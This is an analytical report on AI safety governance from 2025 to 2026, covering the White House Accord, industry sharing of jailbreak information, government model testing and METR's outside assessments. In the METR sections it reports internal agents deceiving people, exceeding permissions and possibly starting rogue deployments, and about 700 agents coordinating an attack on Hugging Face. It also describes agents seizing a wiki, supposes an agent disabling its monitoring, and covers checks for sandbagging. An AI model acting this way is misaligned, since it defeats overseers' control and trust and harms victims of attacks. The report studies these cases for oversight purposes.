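The new framework may be an improvement for people who want safety information, because Anthropic now promises more regular reports. But it gives them less assurance that the company will act on what it reports. Anthropic did announce and explain the change, whereas companies that never published the safety evaluations they had promised the White House mostly said nothing more about them.

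### The 2026 White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document, one page of which holds the signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

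- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

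The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord adds no regulatory requirements but leaves open the possibility of making the measures law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

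The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by covering training as well as deployment, so it should reach models that the public can't yet use. It also has auditors check compliance. But the auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers includes a report to the public or a government. A company could therefore follow the Accord exactly while outsiders learned only that an audit had taken place.

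The value of these checks also depends on who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably benefit from strict rules for auditors. The question is still fair, because a developer could choose a firm that knows little about frontier models or badly wants to be hired again.

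The administration has since added dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that members of the government's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX taking part in place of xAI, which it owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

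In October, before there was a deadline, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and it cited the Accord when it announced this. But Anthropic had separately committed to stronger outside assessment in September, so it may have given this access even without the Accord. METR can publish its results, though its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

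### Cost, vagueness and the lack of a checker

Companies might fail to keep promises because keeping them is expensive, because the wording is too vague to bind them, or because nobody checks. The table compares eight promises on all three. The cost entries are rough judgements, since companies don't publish these figures.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Wording | Can outsiders check? | Result |
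|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do (2023) | Very low | Clear | Yes | 16 of 16 companies |
| Join a safety forum (2023) | Very low | Clear | Yes | 16 of 16 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws (2023) | Low | Fairly clear | Yes | 8 of 16 earned no points |
| Publish safety evaluations (2023) | Moderate | Fairly clear | Yes | 5 of 16 |
| Publish a safety framework (2024) | Moderate | Clear, with a deadline | Yes | 12 of 20 |
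| Share risk information with governments (2023) | Moderate | Vague | Hardly | Evidence for 2 of 16 |
| Protect model weights (2023) | High | Partly clear | Hardly | Average score of 17% |
| Pause if safeguards fall short (Anthropic, 2023) | Very high | Fairly clear | Partly | Withdrawn in 2026 |

Cost explains the pattern best, though not all of it. Every company did the things that cost almost nothing or helped it sell its models, and Anthropic withdrew the promise that could have cost it the most. But half the signatories scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, even though these are cheap and companies have good reason to advertise them, since more outsiders would then look for flaws. Cost also doesn't easily explain Google's delay, because a model card costs very little compared with a model, and the company said it had already done the tests. Google may have cared less about publishing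 the card on time than about the launch.

Vague wording doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the low scores, because companies didn't score worst on the vaguest promises. They averaged 55% on the commitment on societal risks, about the same as overall, even though it includes phrases as loose as "protecting children". Very few got credit for a programme to detect insider threats, which is far more specific. Vague wording can make a promise easier to keep, at least on paper.

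Vague promises make it harder to hold a company to its word. Partly because of how the commitments were worded, Wang and her co-scorers initially disagreed on 24% of their decisions, compared with 11% for the scorers of the 2025 transparency index. Google could defend its delay because the Seoul text is unclear about whether an experimental release counts as deployment. By contrast, Anthropic's promise to pause was specific enough that the company had to withdraw it openly.

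It is harder to test whether a checker would have helped, because the White House never appointed one. Companies averaged 64% on public reporting, which anyone can check, and only 17% on weight security, which outsiders can hardly check. But the scorers used only published evidence, so their method favours promises to publish. Comparing different items of public reporting is fairer, because anyone can check all of them. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities but only five published safety evaluations, so the chance of being caught was not enough by itself to make companies keep their promises. The Seoul frameworks are further evidence of this. Anyone could see which companies had missed the deadline, but eight of those companies still had no framework ten months later.

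A checker probably makes more difference when a broken promise has consequences, such as lost customers or a stricter law. None of the three agreements with governments contains a penalty. The Accord's deadline of 31 December is a weak test because hiring an auditor is cheap and everyone can see whether a company has done it, so the signatories will probably comply. A better test will be whether they let their auditors publish unfavourable findings, and whether any of them delays a model because of one.

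## Confidential sharing with rivals and with government institutes

AI developers promised the White House that they would share information about risks with each other and with governments, but outsiders could hardly check whether they did. Developers have since set up formal channels for both kinds of sharing. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to exchange some safety information, and by May 2026 five developers had agreements that let a US government institute test their models before release.

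### What the forum's members agreed to share

The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* recounts that it spent a year working with their experts and lawyers on what they could exchange and what legal protection they needed. Information has to fall into one of three categories:

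- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safeguards or security. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer has forbidden, and ways of corrupting its training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be and how they operate.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

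The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, planning for incidents, testing models and creating training data to fix a known safety gap. A company may not use a rival's report just to improve its own product. This rule is probably easy to follow when the report describes a jailbreak, but harder when it describes a capability of concern. A company that learns that a rival's model can carry out a difficult cyberattack also learns how advanced the rival is, and it can't forget this when planning its own research.

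If Anthropic finds a jailbreak that might work on other companies' models, the agreement lets it send the details to teams working on the same problem at other member companies. The forum had already helped notify researchers in similar jobs at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three documents about the channel. None explains whether the forum's staff read a report before passing it on, whether every member receives it, whether it names the sender, or how long the process takes. The forum says the agreement is voluntary and enables members to share information, so a member can apparently withhold anything it chooses.

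As of May 2026, only members could receive the information, which left out governments, independent researchers and developers such as xAI. The forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers and was considering how to include governments. The three categories also don't clearly cover some of the information that outsiders most want, such as how much of a company's code humans review or how much AI is speeding up its research. The agents that took over a German wiki might count as a case of model autonomy, but OpenAI would have decided whether to tell the other members.

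### What members have shared so far

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum also used this information to write guidance and build test datasets on dual-use prompts, which are requests about subjects like biology that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. By May, the forum credited these exchanges with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

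It described no improvements and gave no figures, so members could have exchanged hundreds of reports or sent only one or two each. The Frontier Model Forum hoped to say more about its dual-use work later in 2026, but its *Publications* page, which runs to the end of July, lists neither a title on the subject nor the text of the agreement. The Future of Life Institute had already complained in November 2025 that it was unclear how the agreement worked in practice.

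The best outside evidence that companies use the channel is Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the three companies were sharing information through the forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. Meserole (2026), the forum's director, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that this matters for safety because the copy gains the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards.

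But distillation also costs these companies money, and each is a victim of someone else's misconduct, so they have good reason to warn one another about it. We can't infer much from this case about whether a company would tell its rivals about its own failure, such as an internal agent that got around its monitoring.

### Does the channel need to be this secret?

The forum argues that companies will share candidly only if they trust the recipients and don't fear fines, lawsuits or the loss of a commercial advantage. It kept the agreement narrow so that the people who can act on warnings would get useful ones without a mass of irrelevant reports. Meserole adds that building on existing relationships is faster than creating new institutions. These reasons are plausible, and some of the content clearly has to stay secret, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers.

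The forum seems to have less reason to keep aggregate figures secret. It could publish the number of reports in each category, the typical time between a discovery and a warning, and the number of warnings that led a recipient to change something. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these figures. The forum could reasonably object that members might send trivial reports to raise their numbers, but a count of the flaws that recipients had fixed would be harder to inflate.

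More openness would also help the forum answer doubts about its independence. Its members are the companies whose conduct it describes, and it depends on the industry for support. Its policy against lobbying removes one source of suspicion, but it could still be reluctant to announce that its members had shared very little.

### Which exchanges competition law makes risky

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. He thinks companies may avoid even safety work that would probably pass this test, because an investigation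 would cost them money and damage their reputations.

The table shows roughly where the risk lies. Its ratings are judgements based on these principles, and a court would look at the details of each agreement.

| What rivals exchange or agree | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and attackers' methods | Low | Says little about prices or product plans |
| Safety test methods, and results for released models | Low | Rivals can already use the models |
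| Accounts of accidents and near misses | Low to moderate | May reveal details of an unreleased product |
| Test results for unreleased models | Moderate | May reveal what a rival will sell, and when |
| Release dates, prices or computing capacity | High | Could help companies avoid competing |
| A joint pause in development | Very high | A court may see it as an agreement to restrict output |

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation but focused on models that were already public. Felstead suggests they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

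The hardest case is a joint pause, in which several labs agree to tell each other when a model fails a safety threshold and then all stop developing such models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but restricting output is one of the main things the Sherman Act was meant to prevent. The labs would face less legal risk if one warned the rest and each decided for itself what to do, because the law targets agreements.

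Companies can't remove the antitrust risk just by sending information through a third party. The American Action Forum, a think tank, gives the example of Agri Stats, an information exchange for the meat industry. The US Justice Department accused Agri Stats of distributing sensitive information that helped producers raise prices and cut output, and the two sides later settled.

An intermediary therefore has to be careful about what it passes on. It could examine an unreleased model and tell other developers which safeguard failed, but leave out the model's general abilities and release date. Leaving these out would also reduce the risk that news of one company's progress makes the others speed up. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, but it hasn't published how.

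### Prior guidance and the fight over an exemption

American companies used to have more official guidance. DLA Piper (2026) says that guidelines from 2000 created "safety zones" for certain collaborations between competitors, and that a set of health-care policy statements did the same for some exchanges of information. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have withdrawn the health-care statements and, in December 2024, withdrew the 2000 guidelines. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the agencies asked the public in February 2026 what new guidance should contain.

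CEI, a free-market think tank, asked them to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The International Center for Law & Economics pointed to the companies cooperating against distillation, which were still unsure what they could lawfully tell each other. So legal doubt seems to have kept companies from sharing some information even where they strongly wanted to. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) included a debate on whether existing law was clear enough.

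In the meantime, companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal before they carry it out, though Felstead calls this more onerous than relying on general guidance. A law on joint research has courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts the exchange of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers relevant AI research, but he would rather Congress said so explicitly.

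Some companies have gone much further and asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down AI development together, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports. The administration's term implies that the companies want to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also questioned their sincerity because they were asking for more regulation and an exemption at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers a suit claiming that these companies had already coordinated a slowdown, possibly harming paying subscribers.

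This dispute has little to do with warning a rival about a jailbreak. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) mentions a bill by Senators Banks and Schiff that would exempt only the sharing of threat information. Such a narrow exemption would probably cover most of what the forum's members exchange, and it would be more likely to pass if companies didn't tie it to a slowdown.

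The administration has itself encouraged some coordination. Stan notes that Ferguson attended the meeting where the White House Accord's signatories agreed on dates for hiring auditors and setting internal standards. A federal case against those plans now seems unlikely, but his attendance gives the companies no formal protection and wouldn't stop a private plaintiff from suing.

### Testing agreements with government institutes

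A company that gives information to a government doesn't have the antitrust problem that comes with sharing it with rivals, and it can hand over the model itself instead of a report about it. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. xAI isn't in the Frontier Model Forum, so the industry's own information sharing doesn't include it.

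NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI's evaluators can test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be capable of carrying it out. Experts from across the government can take part and can test in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

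This is considerable access for a body with no power to demand it. But the evaluations are mainly about national security, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so officials don't necessarily learn much from them about how a company uses its models internally. NIST says the agreements lead to voluntary product improvements, but it gives no example and doesn't say whether an evaluation has ever led a company to delay a model.

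In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that added another voluntary scheme. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials must develop classified tests of cyber capabilities and decide which models are advanced enough to count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, thinks the assessments may build on CAISI's existing work.

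The White House finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. The journalist Sherri Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House hadn't disclosed the measures it would use or when companies would start. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the document was still secret on 10 September. Classifying the test questions makes sense because a developer could train a model to do well on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules for taking part.

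CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has become less open and less stable. An Associated Press investigation, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center no longer published its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

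Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope that the center will gain influence and money. A company deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model now has to consider who in the White House will see the results, which the public can't read.

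The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation. It has about eight times the American center's $10 million annual budget, and it publishes some results about named models. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had solved one of the institute's complex simulated attacks. Meserole cited the evaluation when he testified to Congress in June. Developers' cooperation is not always prompt, however, and Google reportedly delayed handing over Gemini 2.5.

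### Why sharing information differs from reporting an incident

Two days after publishing a paper on the subject, the Frontier Model Forum presented it at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026. It argued that people often confuse the continuous exchange of safety information with formal reports of incidents. The main differences are:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, often before anything goes wrong | After a defined event, within a set period |
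| Who receives it | Companies, researchers and governments, which also contribute | A government authority |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight |
| Obligation | Voluntary | Usually a legal duty |

For example, a company that discovers a jailbreak can warn other developers before anyone misuses it. If a criminal then uses the jailbreak to cause serious harm, the company may have to file a report with the authorities. The forum handles only the warning, not the mandatory report.

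It argues for keeping the two apart because companies would share less if an early warning automatically triggered a legal duty. It also cautions that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports, since a company may not yet know the cause of an incident, and that an authority that receives reports may lack the staff to act on them. These points are sensible, but a company shouldn't be able to treat a private warning as a substitute for a report. A rule could protect sharing without changing the duty to report. The company in the example would face no penalty for having warned its rivals, but it would still have to tell the government about the harm.

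Many important events would still reach neither channel. If a company's internal AI agent disables its own monitoring for an hour but does no damage, the event may be too minor to require a legal report and too embarrassing to share with competitors.

### How anyone could tell that a secret channel works

The forum could fairly easily prove that its members are sharing information. An outside auditor could read its records, trace a sample of warnings to the changes recipients made, and publish only the totals. CAISSI could let an inspector do the same with its evaluations. It would be harder to prove that the warnings caused the changes, because a company might have found the same flaw by itself a week later.

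Researchers could test part of this without access to any records. Suppose they find 40 fairly harmless jailbreaks that work on the models of three forum members. They report 20 of them, chosen at random, to one company and tell nobody about the rest. Two months later, they try all 40 on the other two companies' models. If 14 of the reported jailbreaks have stopped working but only 6 of the unreported ones have, the first company probably passed the warnings on and the others acted on them. If the numbers are about equal, the first company may not have passed them on, or the others may not have acted. This test would work only for flaws that outsiders can find.

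The forum's records don't show what a company decided not to send. If members exchanged 50 reports on jailbreaks in a year and none on autonomous behaviour, the forum's staff couldn't tell whether members had seen no such behaviour or had all kept it to themselves. A government institute has a similar problem, since it can test the models that a company submits but not a more capable one that the company never mentions. A year without a disaster would prove little, because disasters may be rare with or without the channel. To find what is missing, someone independent would have to compare a company's internal records with what it had shared.

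## METR's assessments inside AI companies, 2025 to 2026

METR has probably come closer than any other outside organization to making this comparison. In August 2025 it was still testing single models around the time of their release, and a year later it was studying Anthropic's unpublished research data. The terms changed with almost every project, so METR's record shows how much companies will let a voluntary intermediary see and how much of that it can publish.

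METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to models and free tokens, the units they use to measure model usage. METR lists 15 reports since March 2023 on how well models can act autonomously. OpenAI or Anthropic cooperated on 12. For the other three, METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba without the developers' involvement.

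METR has strict rules to protect the confidential information that developers share with it. Only the METR researchers who work on an unreleased model may know about it, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR also forbids staff to comment on a developer based on non-public information. Outside official communications, staff should also avoid saying that no lab is close to being able to do some task, because someone with inside knowledge would reveal some of it by saying so. These rules make it safer for developers to share information with METR, but they also mean that most of what METR learns can reach the public only through its official reports, which companies have a say in.

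The rules don't protect METR from attackers. METR spent more on security after this year's attacks, including a failed attempt to reach its internal data (METR, 2026).

### From testing a model to questioning its maker

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it had to consider that a reassuring result might be misleading. The model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills, or OpenAI might have trained it in a way that made its written reasoning a poor guide to what it was doing. METR could look for signs of deliberate underperformance, and judged it unlikely, but only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model.

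METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. The answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A checklist is an easy way to get facts that tests can't provide, but it depends on the developer answering honestly.

OpenAI also reviewed METR's report before publication. Some agreements from before 2026 required METR to submit certain reports to the company for review and approval. A company with that power can have criticism removed without readers being able to tell.

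In October 2025 METR tried a different kind of work, reviewing a risk assessment that Anthropic had written about its own models. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without its redactions, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR thought this was much closer to the outside scrutiny it hoped for, but acknowledged that its methods wouldn't have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

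In its next review, in March 2026, METR examined two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly (METR 2026). In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and did not think the argument adequately supported the company's conclusion (METR 2026).

Anthropic based part of its argument on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. METR also knew from its own research that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work. In a randomised trial published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster.

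Few outsiders could have raised all these objections. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other projects. METR didn't consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR far more access than before, so the harsh verdict does not seem to have damaged relations much.

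### Four companies in one report

Someone reviewing a company's own argument can mostly judge only the risks the company chose to write about. METR itself chose the question for the Frontier Risk Report, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. It asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission.

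All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) adds that companies privately reported incidents in which their agents had misbehaved. Outsiders might otherwise never have learned of some of these incidents, so a voluntary process is useful even if it collects only a few of them.

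METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a joint report for the public. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made some small corrections and additions in response, but no company had the right to approve the text.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a priority. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. It expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop within months.

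The report also contains an unusually frank account of what METR conceded to the companies:

- Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
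- METR contested relatively few redactions, because it depends on good relations with the companies.
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

Leaving out a claim one can't defend is normal editing, but METR didn't say whether it was equally strict with claims that favored the companies. If it wasn't, the report makes the companies look somewhat better than the evidence did.

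The option to leave silently probably weakened METR's position more. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether a fifth started and left. The option also gave each company leverage in any dispute over redactions, since METR could lose the company by insisting. METR may have had no other way to get four rivals to take part in an untried process. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation.

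The lack of comparisons has a drawback too. METR gave a joint verdict, which makes the company with the weakest safeguards look much like the one with the strongest, just as the certifier in the five-lab example awards every lab the same certificate. Customers and investors could learn from the verdict that the industry had a problem, but they couldn't use it to reward the company handling the problem best.

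### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let an outside team investigate, made up of two METR staff members, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from the research organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), and published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

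They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. In less than a week, the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files and worked out their own hierarchy and rules for cooperating. Many joined at least partly to help other agents, although each had its own task.

OpenAI published a technical report on the same incident at about the same time, so readers could compare the company's account with that of outsiders who had seen its records. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew. He thought it had one important new fact and some sensible plans for improvement, but said little about how OpenAI made its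 decisions. He found the outside team's report astonishing by comparison. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI wrote about what it would fix, while METR concentrated on what the agents did and why. Even so, the public would know much less about how the agents organised themselves if OpenAI had been the only source.

OpenAI may have found it easier to open its records after an incident than at other times. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter quiet for long. The investigators also had a narrow question, and much of their evidence was the agents' messages, which contain fewer trade secrets than data about how the company trains its models. The agents that took over a German wiki had a smaller victim, and the public heard about them only many months later. Outsiders can't ask for an investigation of something they have never heard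 of, so access after an incident can't replace regular access.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next project took much longer and examined a more sensitive subject, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to a passage from METR's report quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic also took the unusual step of sharing its forecasts for a future model.

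Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, which neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR still got more access than it had expected.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The team was not unanimous, and the estimate depends heavily on the method:

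| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's index of test scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

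The index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The confidence interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include, so it makes the estimate look more precise than it is. METR said the figure of 1.4 may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

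Inside access clearly improved the estimate. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of unreleased models make it hard to believe that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace, as someone who looked only at public models could argue. He adds that the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones.

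METR was much less sure about the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right because programmers in its earlier trial felt faster with AI but were actually slower. Even if the staff were correct, research as a whole may have sped up by less, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the computers to run it.

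Tadepalli (2026), an outsider, has since challenged the 80% figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli argues that researchers who work faster need more computing power to test their ideas, so a company has good reason to give them more. The paper uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only about 46%. After adjusting for compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

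METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute researchers use for experiments. A policy limiting that compute would slow research more if Tadepalli is right. Anthropic considers information about its compute commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't settle the question with public data.

### What Anthropic redacted and why

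Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said it couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they hid.

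Some of the most useful parts are missing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, acknowledged on social media that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that rivals could use the details to speed up their own work and that the information had commercial value. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

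Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence is serious. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know more about each other's capabilities can take more risk. A list of what speeds up research would also be more useful to a rival than a test score, and the public would gain nothing if Anthropic helped the other labs accelerate. But withholding the evidence also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of it would have helped a competitor.

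This is a reason to keep the evidence from rivals, but Anthropic could still show it to a government, or to a second evaluator who would report only whether METR had read it fairly. A second reading would be worth having, because METR's own staff disagreed about the estimate, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence. Mowshowitz, who was willing to accept the redactions to get a report at all, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

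### Two versions of the August report

Concern about rivals does not explain everything that Anthropic kept private. In its public risk report in August 2026, the company said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The press repeated this. For example, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

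METR saw a private version of the report, which was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

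The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess. But a reader could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3, and would not have known that the company thought it might already have passed 2. It's hard to see how a rival could have used the difference between "less than 2" and "roughly 2" to speed up its own research. The public learned of the difference nearly three months later, and only because an outsider had read both versions.

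The wording also affects how Anthropic applies its own rules. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who was not speaking for the assessment team, concluded from its published report and the text of Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

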